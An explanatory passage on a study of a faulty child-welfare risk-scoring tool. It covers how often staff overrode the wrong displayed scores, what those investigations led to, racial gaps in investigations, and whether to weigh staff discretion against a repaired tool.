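The screen showed the correct score for only 22% of 10,946 calls, although most errors were small. The displayed score was too low in 53% of calls and too high in 24%. When it was too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as for calls with the same correct score displayed accurately. The fault also hid 69% of the flags that should have appeared, yet staff investigated those calls about as often as calls where the flag appeared.

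Staff overrode the tool more often when it understated the risk. They had the caller's account and could still look up the correct records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. They may have been less independent when the screen showed a flag by mistake. There were only 41 such calls, but staff seem to have investigated them more often than similar ones, and fewer of those investigations led to services for the family.

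Fogliato and colleagues warn that the errors were not random, since other facts about a call partly predicted them. Among investigated calls, those displayed with too low a score had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, compared with calls whose correct score was the same but was displayed accurately. This suggests that staff were right to investigate these calls, and that the calls were riskier in ways that even the correct score missed. Staff may have been reacting to a worrying call without noticing anything wrong with the score. If so, they might not catch a fault that affected ordinary-sounding calls.

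Nobody learns whether a family needed services unless staff investigate, and the county can investigate only so many calls, so investigating some can displace others. Suppose staff investigate 60 calls that the faulty score would have dismissed, and 24 of them lead to services. If those 60 investigations displaced others that would have led to services in 30 cases, the overrides reduced the number of families who got help. Offering services is also a decision by the agency, and it doesn't show that a child ended up safer.

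The overrides may have narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Staff investigated 62% of calls about Black children and 53% of other calls. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if staff had followed the displayed scores alone and investigated the same share of calls overall, those rates would have been 66% and 51%. But that comparison uses the faulty scores, so a working tool might have produced a smaller gap.

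A county deciding how much discretion to give staff should compare their decisions with those of a repaired tool. Suppose the faulty tool alone would miss 100 children in danger, staff using it miss 60, and the repaired tool alone would miss 40. The staff's overrides prevent 40 misses, which is a good reason to keep staff reviewing the tool's decisions while faults remain possible. But repairing the tool would prevent 60 misses even without overrides, and staff who are good at correcting a faulty tool may still make the results worse once it is repaired.
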